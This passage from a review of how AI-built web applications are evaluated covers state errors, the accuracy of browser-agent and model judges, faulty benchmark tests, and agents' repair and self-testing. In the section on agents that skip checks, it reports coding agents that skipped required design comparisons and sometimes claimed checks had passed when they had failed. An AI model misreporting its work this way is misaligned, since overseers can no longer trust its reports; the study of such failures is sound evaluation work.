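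Another fault appeared only after two actions. In DeepSeek's version, a user could make task B depend on task A, but then making task C depend on A as well changed the first link, leaving a chain from A to C to B.

The study doesn't report how many features worked, so its 23 failures show what goes wrong but not how often. In 11 of them, an action was not connected, or was wrongly connected, to something the user could see or expected the application to save.

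Vir and colleagues built a static checker for faults of this kind. The user points to parts of the page and states what should happen, and the tool turns this into a rule. For the booking page, one rule might be:

P(persist(bookings) | A(bookButton)) = 1

The 1 means "always" and a 0 would mean "never", so the notation doesn't involve real probabilities. The tool checks that the code behind the Book button saves the bookings and that other code reads them back when the page loads. It can detect a lost booking because the user's rule supplies the requirement that ordinary static checks lack.

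The checker found all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four applications and raised no false alarms. The most that any language model found in the same code was 26. The comparison favours the checker, because every planted fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written, while the models had to find the faults without those rules. The checker can't fully analyse applications made with React, which builds much of the page while the program runs, so the booking page in this example would have to be written in plain JavaScript.

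The faults the models missed often involved two pieces of code that each looked correct on their own. In one shop, the checkout read a summary of the cart, but applying a discount code had reset that summary to zero.

### Can models predict what a program will do?

Models may miss such faults because they have trouble following a value through a program. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SWE-FLUX, a set of 480 questions about what happens when a particular test or group of tests runs in one of 12 real Python projects. The researchers ran the tests to record the correct answers. The models could read the project's files but couldn't run anything.

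GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% of its answers correct. Its results varied widely by type of question. These are the scores for questions about a single test:

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines run within a function? | 69.6% | 53.9% |
| What values do variables and objects hold? | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Which functions call each other, and in what order? | 25.6% | 16.4% |
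| Where does each value come from? | 6.8% | 1.7% |

The last row concerns *data flow*. Suppose the booking page sets the price to 80, changes it to 100 if the date falls on a weekend, and then multiplies it by the number of nights. The price used in the multiplication comes from the first line on a weekday and from the second on a weekend. A reader who doesn't follow the actual run might list both lines as the source.

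GPT-5.4 made this kind of mistake many times in one function from SymPy, an algebra library, where it listed 260 connections between values and their uses although only 44 occurred in the run. Strict scoring partly explains why the data-flow scores are so low, since a single missing connection makes the whole answer wrong. But Taherkhani and colleagues inspected 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and found that only 7% were near misses or differences of format.

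Models sometimes identified the correct path through the code but still reported the wrong values, for example by giving the value a variable had in an earlier iteration of a loop. Knowing which lines run is therefore not enough to find a state error.

These results don't show how often models write such errors, because a coding agent can normally run its program and print the values instead of predicting them. But running the program only shows what happens with the inputs the agent chooses, so an agent that doesn't try booking a room after a refund won't see that failure.

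### What each study counts as a state error

The studies use the idea of state in different ways, so their scores can't be placed on a single scale.

| Study | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| *WebRISE* | A required transition doesn't produce the expected result, or the tester can't reach its starting state |
| *UI2App* | An interaction is missing or faulty, or its effect doesn't reach far enough |
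| Huang and colleagues | The program finishes with different data from the reference program |
| Vir and colleagues | An action lacks an effect that the user expects, or has one that the user has ruled out |
| Taherkhani and colleagues | A model wrongly predicts the values in a program, which may itself be correct |

Papers define "persistence" differently. *UI2App* requires only that data survive a change of page within the application, which an application can achieve by keeping the data in memory. Vir and colleagues require data to survive a reload. One of the *UI2App* tasks is a to-do list. Claude Sonnet 4.6's version keeps the tasks only in memory, so they disappear when the user reloads the page, and it would fail the rule of Vir and colleagues. Kimi K2.5's version also saves the tasks in the browser's storage, so they come back after a reload.

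## How far can automatic judgements of behaviour be trusted?

Most of the scores for state errors came from software rather than from people using the programs. *WebRISE* used a browser agent, and *UI2App* used a model that examines code and screenshots. Any such automatic check can accept something that doesn't work (a *false pass*) or reject something that does (a *false failure*).

### Four kinds of oracle

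A *scripted test* is a fixed list of browser commands. For the booking page, a script might type a date into a field named "arrival", click Book, open the second page and look for the date there. Scripts are easy to repeat and normally give the same result each time, but this one would fail a correct page whose field was named "check-in". Some benchmarks avoid this problem by specifying the names in the task. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) quotes a task from an older benchmark, Web-Bench, that specifies the class name "list-item" and a width of 300 pixels. Scripts also check only what their author thought of, so the booking script would pass a page that charges for one night too many.

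A browser agent receives the instruction in ordinary language and finds the controls itself, so names matter much less, but it has to operate the page correctly. *WebDevJudge* (2025) describes agents that failed to carry out a feasible task and then declared it impossible. Both agents and models that only read the code also rejected a page element that people accepted, because its text differed from the expected wording. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) reports that the same test can give different results on different runs, because the agent may take another route through the program or judge the outcome differently.

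*EvoWeb*, which tests 32 web applications as they grow over ten requests each, limits these errors by excluding hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation from its tests. These exclusions, made after engineers had inspected about 200 test runs, prevent many false failures, but the tests will miss a slider that does nothing. In a later audit of 300 runs, the agent agreed with people on 87.0% of the tests of new features and was slightly too lenient on tests that combined features.

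Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The audit also gives *kappa*, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.69 imply a chance agreement of about 0.58. Two evaluators who gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the actual evaluators, would have agreed on more than half of the tests.

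A model that reads the code can find faults that no test happens to trigger. One *UI2App* task is a language-learning quiz with answer tiles and a Check button. The six generated versions look almost the same in a screenshot, but in four of them the button has no code behind it, which is obvious from the source. Faults spread over several files are harder to find by reading, since models often can't predict the values in a running program. Simpler measures capture even less. I-WebGenBench's probe detects only that something on the page changed, and *Mage*'s mechanism score compares names and events in the code.

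Human testers see what a user would see, but they are slow and don't always agree with each other.

| Oracle | What it observes | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | The elements and values named in the script | A fault the script doesn't check | A correct page with different names |
| Browser agent | The page's responses to clicks and typing | A fault with no obvious sign on the screen | A control the agent can't operate |
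| Model reading code and screenshots | The source code and the page at rest | Code that looks connected but isn't | A correct but unusual solution |
| Human tester | The page in use | A fault outside the steps tested | A stricter reading of the specification than intended |

### Four agents and three people

Tran and colleagues tested how much the choice of browser agent matters for Vibe Code Bench. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build applications from the same six specifications, which gave 18 applications with 1,401 substeps. Two of three human reviewers tested each application and marked every substep as passed or failed, without knowing which model had built the application or what the other reviewer had decided. Four models, acting as browser agents, then tested the same applications.

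These are the percentages of substeps on which each pair agreed:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | – | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Reviewer B | 93.6% | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Three of the agents came within a few points of the rate at which people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 did worse than random guessing, although it was one of the best models at building the applications, scoring 53.5%.

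GPT-5.2 agreed with reviewers so rarely that most of its errors must have been in one direction, and it probably failed far too many steps. If reviewers passed about two thirds of the steps, an evaluator that failed every step would agree with them on about a third. The costs also fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 cost about 9 cents per workflow and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.48, so GPT-5.2 may have stopped early.

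The alignment study compares verdicts on steps and doesn't rank the three builders under each evaluator. If GPT-5.2 did mark nearly everything as failed, using it as the evaluator would push every model's score towards zero and make the ranking close to meaningless. The other three agents would probably preserve large differences between models, but could easily reverse small ones.

Tran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 test the same 18 applications five times. The scores had standard errors of 1 to 3 points, compared with 3.5 to 5 points when the models rebuilt the applications. They conclude that only near-ties need caution. But repeating a test measures consistency, not accuracy, and an agent that marked every step as failed would be perfectly consistent. The agreement figures also pool the three builders, so they can't show whether a Claude agent is more lenient towards applications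 that Claude built.

Errors on single steps matter more now that Vals AI requires a workflow to pass every step, instead of 90% of them. Suppose a workflow has ten steps that all work, and the agent wrongly fails 5% of steps at random. The workflow would pass 91% of the time under the old rule, which allowed one failed step, and 60% of the time under the new one. Vals AI's second review should remove many of these errors, but it covers only failed steps, so false passes remain.

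### How 84% agreement can hide missed faults

An overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish false passes from false failures. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. Lovable built 100 web applications, and annotators wrote a checklist for each one and recorded which items failed. The annotators kept revising the applications until each had enough faults to find, so the failure rate isn't typical. Browser agents then received the original request for each application, wrote their own checklists and looked for faults.

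None of the ten models did well. GPT-5.1 had the best overall result, but it found only 33.3% of the faults (its *recall*), and only 25.8% of the faults it reported were real (its *precision*). Claude Opus 4.5 had higher precision (33.0%) but lower recall (16.5%).

Much of the low recall comes from incomplete checklists. They covered at most 66% of the items on the human checklists, and a fault that the checklist omits counts as a pass. The agents also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear evidence either way, and some reported a fault when the page was only slow to update.

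Results improved when the agents were given the human checklist, which is closer to how Vibe Code Bench works. Even with this list of exactly what to check, GPT-5.1 found only 63.4% of the faults, and 61.0% of the faults reported by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were real. These models are all about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

At first sight this conflicts with the 86% agreement in Vibe Code Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the agent. The two results are compatible, because most steps in a typical application may work. Take an application with 100 steps, of which 80 work and 20 don't:

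| | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps that work | 72 | 8 |
| 20 steps that don't | 8 | 12 |

The agent gives the correct verdict on 84 of the 100 steps, but it misses 8 of the 20 real faults, and 8 of the 20 faults it reports aren't real. Benchmarks that use browser agents should therefore publish both error rates alongside the overall agreement.

Agents may judge behaviour more reliably when the expected result is stated precisely. *WebTestPilot* (2026) has agents express the expected result as a formal rule, and reports high precision and recall on faults that depend on context. For the booking page, such a rule might require the list to contain exactly one more booking than before, which leaves the agent less room to assume that the page works.

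### UI2App's scorer

In *UI2App*, GPT-6 Luna scores the applications without operating them or being told which model wrote them. To check its verdicts, people ran the applications that the six models had built for 45 of the 95 tasks. Of these 270 applications, 217 worked well enough to test, which gave 1,519 comparisons across the seven categories of interaction.

The scorer and the people agreed 86.4% of the time on whether an application contained a given type of interaction. In the 868 cases where both found the interaction, they agreed 81.8% of the time on whether it worked, partly worked or failed. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the people, whose agreement with each other on outcomes was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

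The average scores for each model were much closer:

| Model | Human score | Automatic score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.46 | 37.30 | +0.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.80 | 22.57 | +3.78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 12.21 | 13.02 | +0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.30 | 7.87 | +0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.76 | 5.20 | −1.56 |
| GLM-4.6V | 3.36 | 1.47 | −1.89 |

The six models ranked in the same order, with a correlation of 0.991 and a mean error of 1.57 points. The correlation stays above 0.99 among the other five models when Claude is excluded, so it doesn't depend on Claude's large lead.

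These figures still make the scorer look somewhat better than it is. The 53 applications that didn't run received zero from both the scorer and the people, so some of the agreement was guaranteed. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale, and GLM-4.6V's automatic score is less than half its human score. People scored Gemini only about half a point above GPT-5.4. The scorer ranked the two in the same order, but its typical error is 1.57 points, so it could easily have reversed them.

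### Correct rankings and wrong verdicts

Averages can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false passes and false failures partly cancel. Suppose three models, A, B and C, write 100 programs each. An automatic judge passes 90% of each model's working programs. It also passes 10% of the broken programs by A and B, and 30% of those by C because they look more convincing.

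| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Working programs passed | 54 | 27 | 18 |
| Broken programs passed | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge's score | 58 | 34 | 42 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Share of passed programs that are broken | 7% | 21% | 57% |

The scores for models A and B are within 4 points of the true values and in the right order, even though the judge is wrong about 10 programs from each. But a user who accepts one of B's programs because it passed has a 21% chance of getting a broken one. A pass is less reliable for B than for A because more of B's programs are broken.

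Model C is the weakest of the three, but it scores 8 points more than B because the judge's errors favour its style. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed such a style in *UI2App*, where its pages were attractive but inactive, though the scorer overrated it by only about half a point. A judge that saw only the screenshots would probably have done much worse.

### When the test itself is wrong

Even a perfect evaluator gives the wrong verdict if the task or its test is faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that looks for such faults. It gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and computer settings, and asks where they contradict each other.

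They first applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks in which a model writes a program to analyse scientific data. Nine subject experts had already helped to check the benchmark. BenchGuard's audit led to 12 defects, in 12 different tasks, that the benchmark's creators confirmed:

| Location | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7 | They name the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv |
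| Reference solution | 4 | It calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
| Evaluation script | 1 | The instructions ask for chemical structures, but the script looks for drug names |

In another task, the instructions gave the wrong path for saving the output. A program that followed them would get the same score as one that crashed, even if its answer was correct, because the script checks a different path.

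Defects in test tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. After the creators repaired the tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, most of the published scores rose, by up to 2.0 points, but one fell by 1.9 points because the old version had been too lenient.

The tool also raises many false alarms. On 50 biology tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. But another 272 of the models' reports didn't match any expert correction. On closer inspection, only 24 of those looked like serious contradictions, and they described five distinct problems. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five models reported and the experts had missed. The audit cost less than 15 dollars, and sorting the unmatched reports took less than an hour.

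These benchmarks cover data analysis, so the rate of 12 in 102 may not apply to web applications. Tu and colleagues also audited ProgramBench, where models rebuild existing programs, and found likely defects in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers have confirmed only some of these defects.

Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting incorrect code pass, as they did for GPT-4o's changes to C projects. Tu and colleagues also cite studies of SWE-bench in which incorrect repairs passed incomplete tests.

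Evaluators can look for both kinds of faulty test before publishing scores. Nukrai and colleagues pooled the results of their five strongest models and found that every test had been passed with full marks at least twice. For 284 of the 288 follow-up requests, a single application passed all five tests. A test that looked for the wrong file would probably never be passed, so this is good evidence that the tests can be passed, but not that they are strict enough. To check strictness, evaluators need programs they know to be faulty, such as the unmodified projects in *OpenHarmony Bench* or the planted faults in *WebRISE*.

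### Matching the oracle to the claim

A browser agent or a model that reads code can be good enough to compare models if their scores differ by much more than the typical error. Evaluators should also check the errors separately for each model, as *UI2App* did, to rule out a case like model C.

A single automatic verdict is not enough to accept an individual program. Running a browser agent three times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. If each run has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeated runs don't correct systematic errors, such as those caused by a control that the agent can never operate. For the most important requirements, such as charging the right price, it is safer to use a script that checks exact expected values and to have a person try the program.

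Claims that a change has broken an existing feature need the same caution. In *EvoWeb*, 5.2% of the tests that had passed earlier no longer fully passed when the agent repeated them after a later request. Nukrai and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator caused some of these changes. The agent disagreed with people on about 13% of the tests of new features, so one pass followed by one failure is weak evidence that anything broke.

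A browser agent can describe the symptom of a fault, such as an empty list of bookings, while a model that reads the code may find the line responsible. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents had to discover bugs in interactive software. With instructions to test in a browser, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 42.0% of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 43.5%. Without those instructions, their success rates fell to 39.5% and 31.5%, respectively. The agents then mostly read the code, ran commands and sent requests to the server, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser in only 2 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. Browser testing added little for GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost only five tasks without the instructions, but it clearly helped GLM 5.3.

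## Do repair and self-testing make separate measures unnecessary?

An agent that can look for bugs in someone else's software can also test its own. Many of the failures in earlier sections come from models that wrote a program in one pass without running it. A coding agent usually installs the packages, reads the error messages and tries again. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reviewed 756 agent runs and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to write a test before the code it checks, even when nobody asks for one.

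Supporters of a single end-to-end score can now argue that if agents fix failed installations and builds themselves, users never see those failures, and only the behaviour of the finished program matters. Vibe Code Bench seems to confirm this, because every application built by its five best models as of March 2026 started successfully.

The argument holds only if repair removes nearly all of the early failures and evaluators lose nothing useful when they stop counting them.

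### Programs that run after repair

The first claim fits the results of Vangala and Malik, whose agents had up to ten rounds of repair. The share of Claude Code's Java programs that ran rose from 18% at the first attempt to 100% after repair. It rose from 44% to 94% for Codex's C++ programs, and from 32% to 100% for Gemini's Python programs. Only six of the 600 programs in the main comparison still failed after repair.

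Most repairs took between one and three rounds. The error messages often named what was missing, which probably helped. Claude Code, for example, repaired all 28 of its C++ programs that had failed for lack of a system library.

The final success rate combines two abilities:

Final rate = first-attempt rate + (1 − first-attempt rate) × repair rate

The repair rate is the share of failed first attempts that the agent fixes. In C++, Codex succeeded on 44% of first attempts and repaired 89% of its failures, so its final success rate was 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.89, or 94%. An agent that succeeded on 90% of first attempts and repaired only 40% of its failures would also reach 94%, but a user who could give the agent only one attempt would much prefer it to Codex.

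Vangala and Malik report that the number of repair rounds also varied between agents by up to a factor of five. The final rate does not reflect this difference, although each round takes time and computing power and gives the agent another chance to change packages that a security team may already have reviewed.

A program can also run when its manifest is wrong. In JavaScript, 48 of Claude Code's 50 programs ran at the first attempt, yet the average F1 for its manifests was only 0.493. Errors in the trace may explain part of that low score, but repair could not have improved those 48 manifests, because nothing had failed.

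Repair is also more likely to fix missing packages than unused ones. A missing package can stop a program and produce an error message, from which the agent can work out what to add. An unused package normally causes no error, so the agent has no reason to remove it. The agent also has no reason to list a package that the program uses but gets only because another package needs it, since leaving it out normally causes no error either. Vangala and Malik compared only the first manifests with what the programs loaded, so their results don't show how accurate the repaired manifests were. The repaired manifests probably had fewer missing packages and about as many unused ones.

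### Builds that pass after repair

Repair was less successful in *UI2App*, where models rebuild web applications from screenshots. After a failed build, the model received the error messages and had up to three rounds to fix the code. The table shows how many failed applications each model repaired and its final interaction score out of 100.

| Model | Built at first | Built after repair | Failures repaired | Interaction |
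|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 4 of 4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 97.9% | 8 of 10 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.7% | 76.8% | 3 of 25 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 71.6% | 82.1% | 10 of 27 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 83.2% | 14 of 30 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.2% | 52.6% | 27 of 72 | 4.6 |

Together the models repaired 66 of 168 failures, or 39%. The limit of three rounds and the size of the applications, which were larger than most of Vangala and Malik's programs, may explain some of the difference from Vangala and Malik's agents. All six models date from early 2026 or before, and each wrote every application only once, so current agents may do much better.

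GPT-5.4 rose from fifth to third on build rate, but it still came fifth on interaction. Its 79 working builds averaged 8.3 on interaction. If the 14 repaired applications were typical, repair added only about 1.2 points to its overall score. For GLM-4.6V, the same estimate gives 2.5 points, more than half of its final 4.6. Repair can therefore matter a lot for a model whose programs rarely build, but it can't raise the score above what the model achieves on programs that build.

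A compiler can't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. The code behind the empty cart in GPT-5.4's online shop was valid, so the model got no error message to prompt a repair.

OpenHarmony Bench shows the same limit with newer models. After repair, nearly all the projects from GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 built successfully, but each model still failed about 40% of the tasks.

### Does testing their own work help agents?

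An agent with a browser can find the empty cart by adding an item and opening the cart page. Tran and colleagues counted how often each of the 16 models in Vibe Code Bench used the browser while building an application. Models that used it more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. The number of file edits barely correlated with the score (0.09).

GPT-5.2, for example, used the browser 26.4 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%.

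The correlation doesn't show that testing caused the higher scores. A more capable model may both write better code and test it more often. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a model that can't get its application to start has little to test in a browser. Agents also use the browser to read documentation, so not all browser use is testing.

Tran and colleagues found that the correlation was still 0.72 after they allowed for the time each model spent, so it doesn't simply reflect longer work. But three of the weaker models, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could not see the pages they opened, which may have reduced both their testing and their scores. The sample is also small, and with 16 independent models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.35 to 0.90.

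A better test keeps the model the same and changes what it can do. Tran and colleagues turned off vision for three models on 20 applications. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, but Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 47 browser games and varied the tools available to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model completed 18 games with all its tools and 6 to 9 with limited access. This is stronger evidence that tools improve the result, although agents use tools to write and inspect code as well as to test it.

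When Zhang and colleagues raised the turn limit from 30 to 120, the number of completed games also rose, from 7 to 18, mainly because more runs produced a game that the evaluation could test. Some of the apparent benefit of self-testing may therefore come from having more time to finish.

### Agents that skip the checks

Agents don't always test their work, even when they can and are instructed to. Guo and colleagues studied the development records in *VISTA*, which first appeared in May 2026 and now includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had instructions to study the designs and then compare every finished page with them. The agent skipped this comparison in 73.0% of the runs and never opened the design images in 44.5%.

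The agents did run other checks, mostly near the end of their work. But verification was incomplete in 27.2% of the runs, and in 8.3% the agent claimed that a check had passed when it had failed. In one run, the agent's script for testing a job board stopped early because a download tool was missing, yet the agent reported in its closing message that the log-in and the pages worked. An evaluator who relied on such messages would overestimate how well the code worked.

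An agent's tests may be weak even if it runs them all. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests from specifications and scored the tests' strength. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.1%, although more than 94% of each agent's tests were valid. If an agent's tests don't cover a fault, its code can pass them all and the agent can stop work with the fault still there.

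*InfraDev* (2026) shows how much a set of tests can miss. Its agents had to extend software for running and training AI models, and were told to keep editing and testing until the work was complete. GPT-6 Sol passed all the official tests on 13 of 19 tasks from a project called Megatron-LM. When the evaluators added further hidden tests, only 10 of those 13 solutions still passed. On another project, the model's success rate fell from 100% to 42.9%.

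### Repair with a specific counterexample

Agents might repair behaviour as well as they repair builds if the feedback were equally precise. Ding (2026) tested this in *Executable but Wrong* using Strudel, a language for writing music as code in a web browser. Some requirements for a piece of music are exact, such as its tempo, its range of notes or when a drum plays.

Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered 200 requests five times without any repair. Of the 4,000 programs, 81.03% compiled but only 15.98% met every hard constraint. For example, if a request asks for a drum on every quarter of a cycle, a program that plays each beat an eighth of a cycle late still compiles and plays in the browser without an error.

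The 15.98% figure understates how well the models handled music. Half of the requests came from human experts, and almost every program written for these broke at least one constraint. Ding attributes this partly to the number of requirements and partly to a rule requiring exact names for the musical tracks. About a third of the programs for the other half met all the constraints, which is still far below the compile rate.

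Ding then gave models 600 faulty programs to repair, with three attempts each. In one condition, the model was told only in general terms that the program had failed. In the other, it received a *counterexample*, a specific case where the program breaks a requirement. For the late drum, the counterexample would show that the first beat falls at 1/8 when the nearest allowed times are 0 and 1/4. It would also point to the responsible code and list the requirements the program already met, so that the model could avoid breaking them.

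| Repair model | General feedback | Counterexample | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 5.17% | 16.00% | 10.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.33% | 19.17% | 14.8 points |

The counterexamples at least tripled the success rate, but more than 80% of the programs remained faulty. Some could not be repaired under the rules, because 142 requests referred to tracks that the required output format didn't include. Excluding those requests, GLM-5.2's success rate with counterexamples would be 21%.

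It is hard to tell which part of the feedback helps. In a separate test, Ding planted simple faults and gave the model one attempt to fix each. The model fixed 85% of them without being told the exact failing case or where the code failed, and adding either detail made almost no difference. Repeated checking between attempts may matter more than these details, or the details may help only with harder faults.

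Restating the constraints before the first attempt didn't help either. When models received a correct, structured list of the constraints along with the request, their success rate fell from 23.17% to 18.67%. The request already stated those constraints, so the list made the prompt longer without adding information, whereas a counterexample shows the model how its own program failed.

A model can receive a counterexample only after someone has stated a requirement precisely and software has checked it. Repair therefore depends on separate checks at every stage. An installer finds missing packages and a compiler finds invalid code, but a further check is needed to find that a booking disappears from the booking page when the visitor changes page. Evaluators could record the results of these checks with little extra work, because the agent needs them anyway.

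### Has the gap narrowed?

The next table lists recent agents alongside models that worked without testing or with only compiler feedback. The behaviour scores use different scales, so only the two Vibe Code Bench rows are close to comparable.

| Test | System | How it worked | Builds or starts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebUIProof*, general pages | Claude Sonnet 4 | older model, direct generation | 69.6% | 46.1% |
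| *WebUIProof*, 3D simulations | Claude Sonnet 4 | older model, direct generation | 100% | 40.2% |
| *UI2App* | GPT-5.4 | older model, one version plus build repair | 83.2% | 6.9% |
| Ding | four models | single pass | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| Vibe Code Bench, March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | agent | 100% | 61.8% |
| Vibe Code Bench, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | agent | 83.5% to 100% | 83.5% |

*WebUIProof* (October 2026) tests generated pages with a browser agent. Its results for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, show why a build rate from one kind of task shouldn't stand in for the rate on another. Nearly a third of the model's general pages failed to build, while all of its 3D simulations built, yet it scored higher on the general pages.

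Vals AI doesn't publish a launch rate for Claude Fable 5.2, but the rate must be at least 83.5% because an application that doesn't start scores zero. On this benchmark, the gap between starting and behaving correctly has therefore narrowed from 38 points in March to at most 16.5 points for the best model in December. The new grading rules complicate the comparison, but they lowered scores overall, so they probably didn't cause the improvement.

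*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, points out that an average like the Vibe Code Bench score doesn't measure whether the whole application works. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

Other benchmarks from autumn 2026 show how large the difference can be. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests web interfaces, five models averaged a task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score but came third on complete applications. The agents in *GameASG-Bench* passed between 97.7% and 99.6% of the checks on their source code, and the best average behaviour score was 93.2%. Yet the most successful agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, met all the essential requirements in only 26 of the 47 games.

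As in ViBench 2.0, part of this difference arises because a game must pass all its essential checks, including about 14 for behaviour.

Agents also have difficulty building complete programs that don't have a web page. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build 186 programs from scratch, including databases and developer tools, and counts a program only if it passes every hidden test. Muse Spark 1.3 succeeded 45.2% of the time and Kimi K3 42.3%. For the newest agents, the gap has therefore narrowed much more for individual features than for whole programs.

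Final scores also depend on the software around the model, which controls its tools and its opportunities to test. In *JoyFrontBench*, GLM-5.3 completed 49.05% of applications with the agent system OpenCode and 40.00% with another, OpenHands. It ranked second among the five models with OpenCode and last with OpenHands.

Models with similar scores can also differ widely in cost. On the December leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were about a point apart, but GPT-6.2 Sol cost $3.23 per task and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $35.77. The models' prices account for some of this difference, and Claude Opus 5.5 also worked for twice as long. Vals AI doesn't report how often each model's first build failed, so readers can't tell how much of that time and money was spent on repairs.
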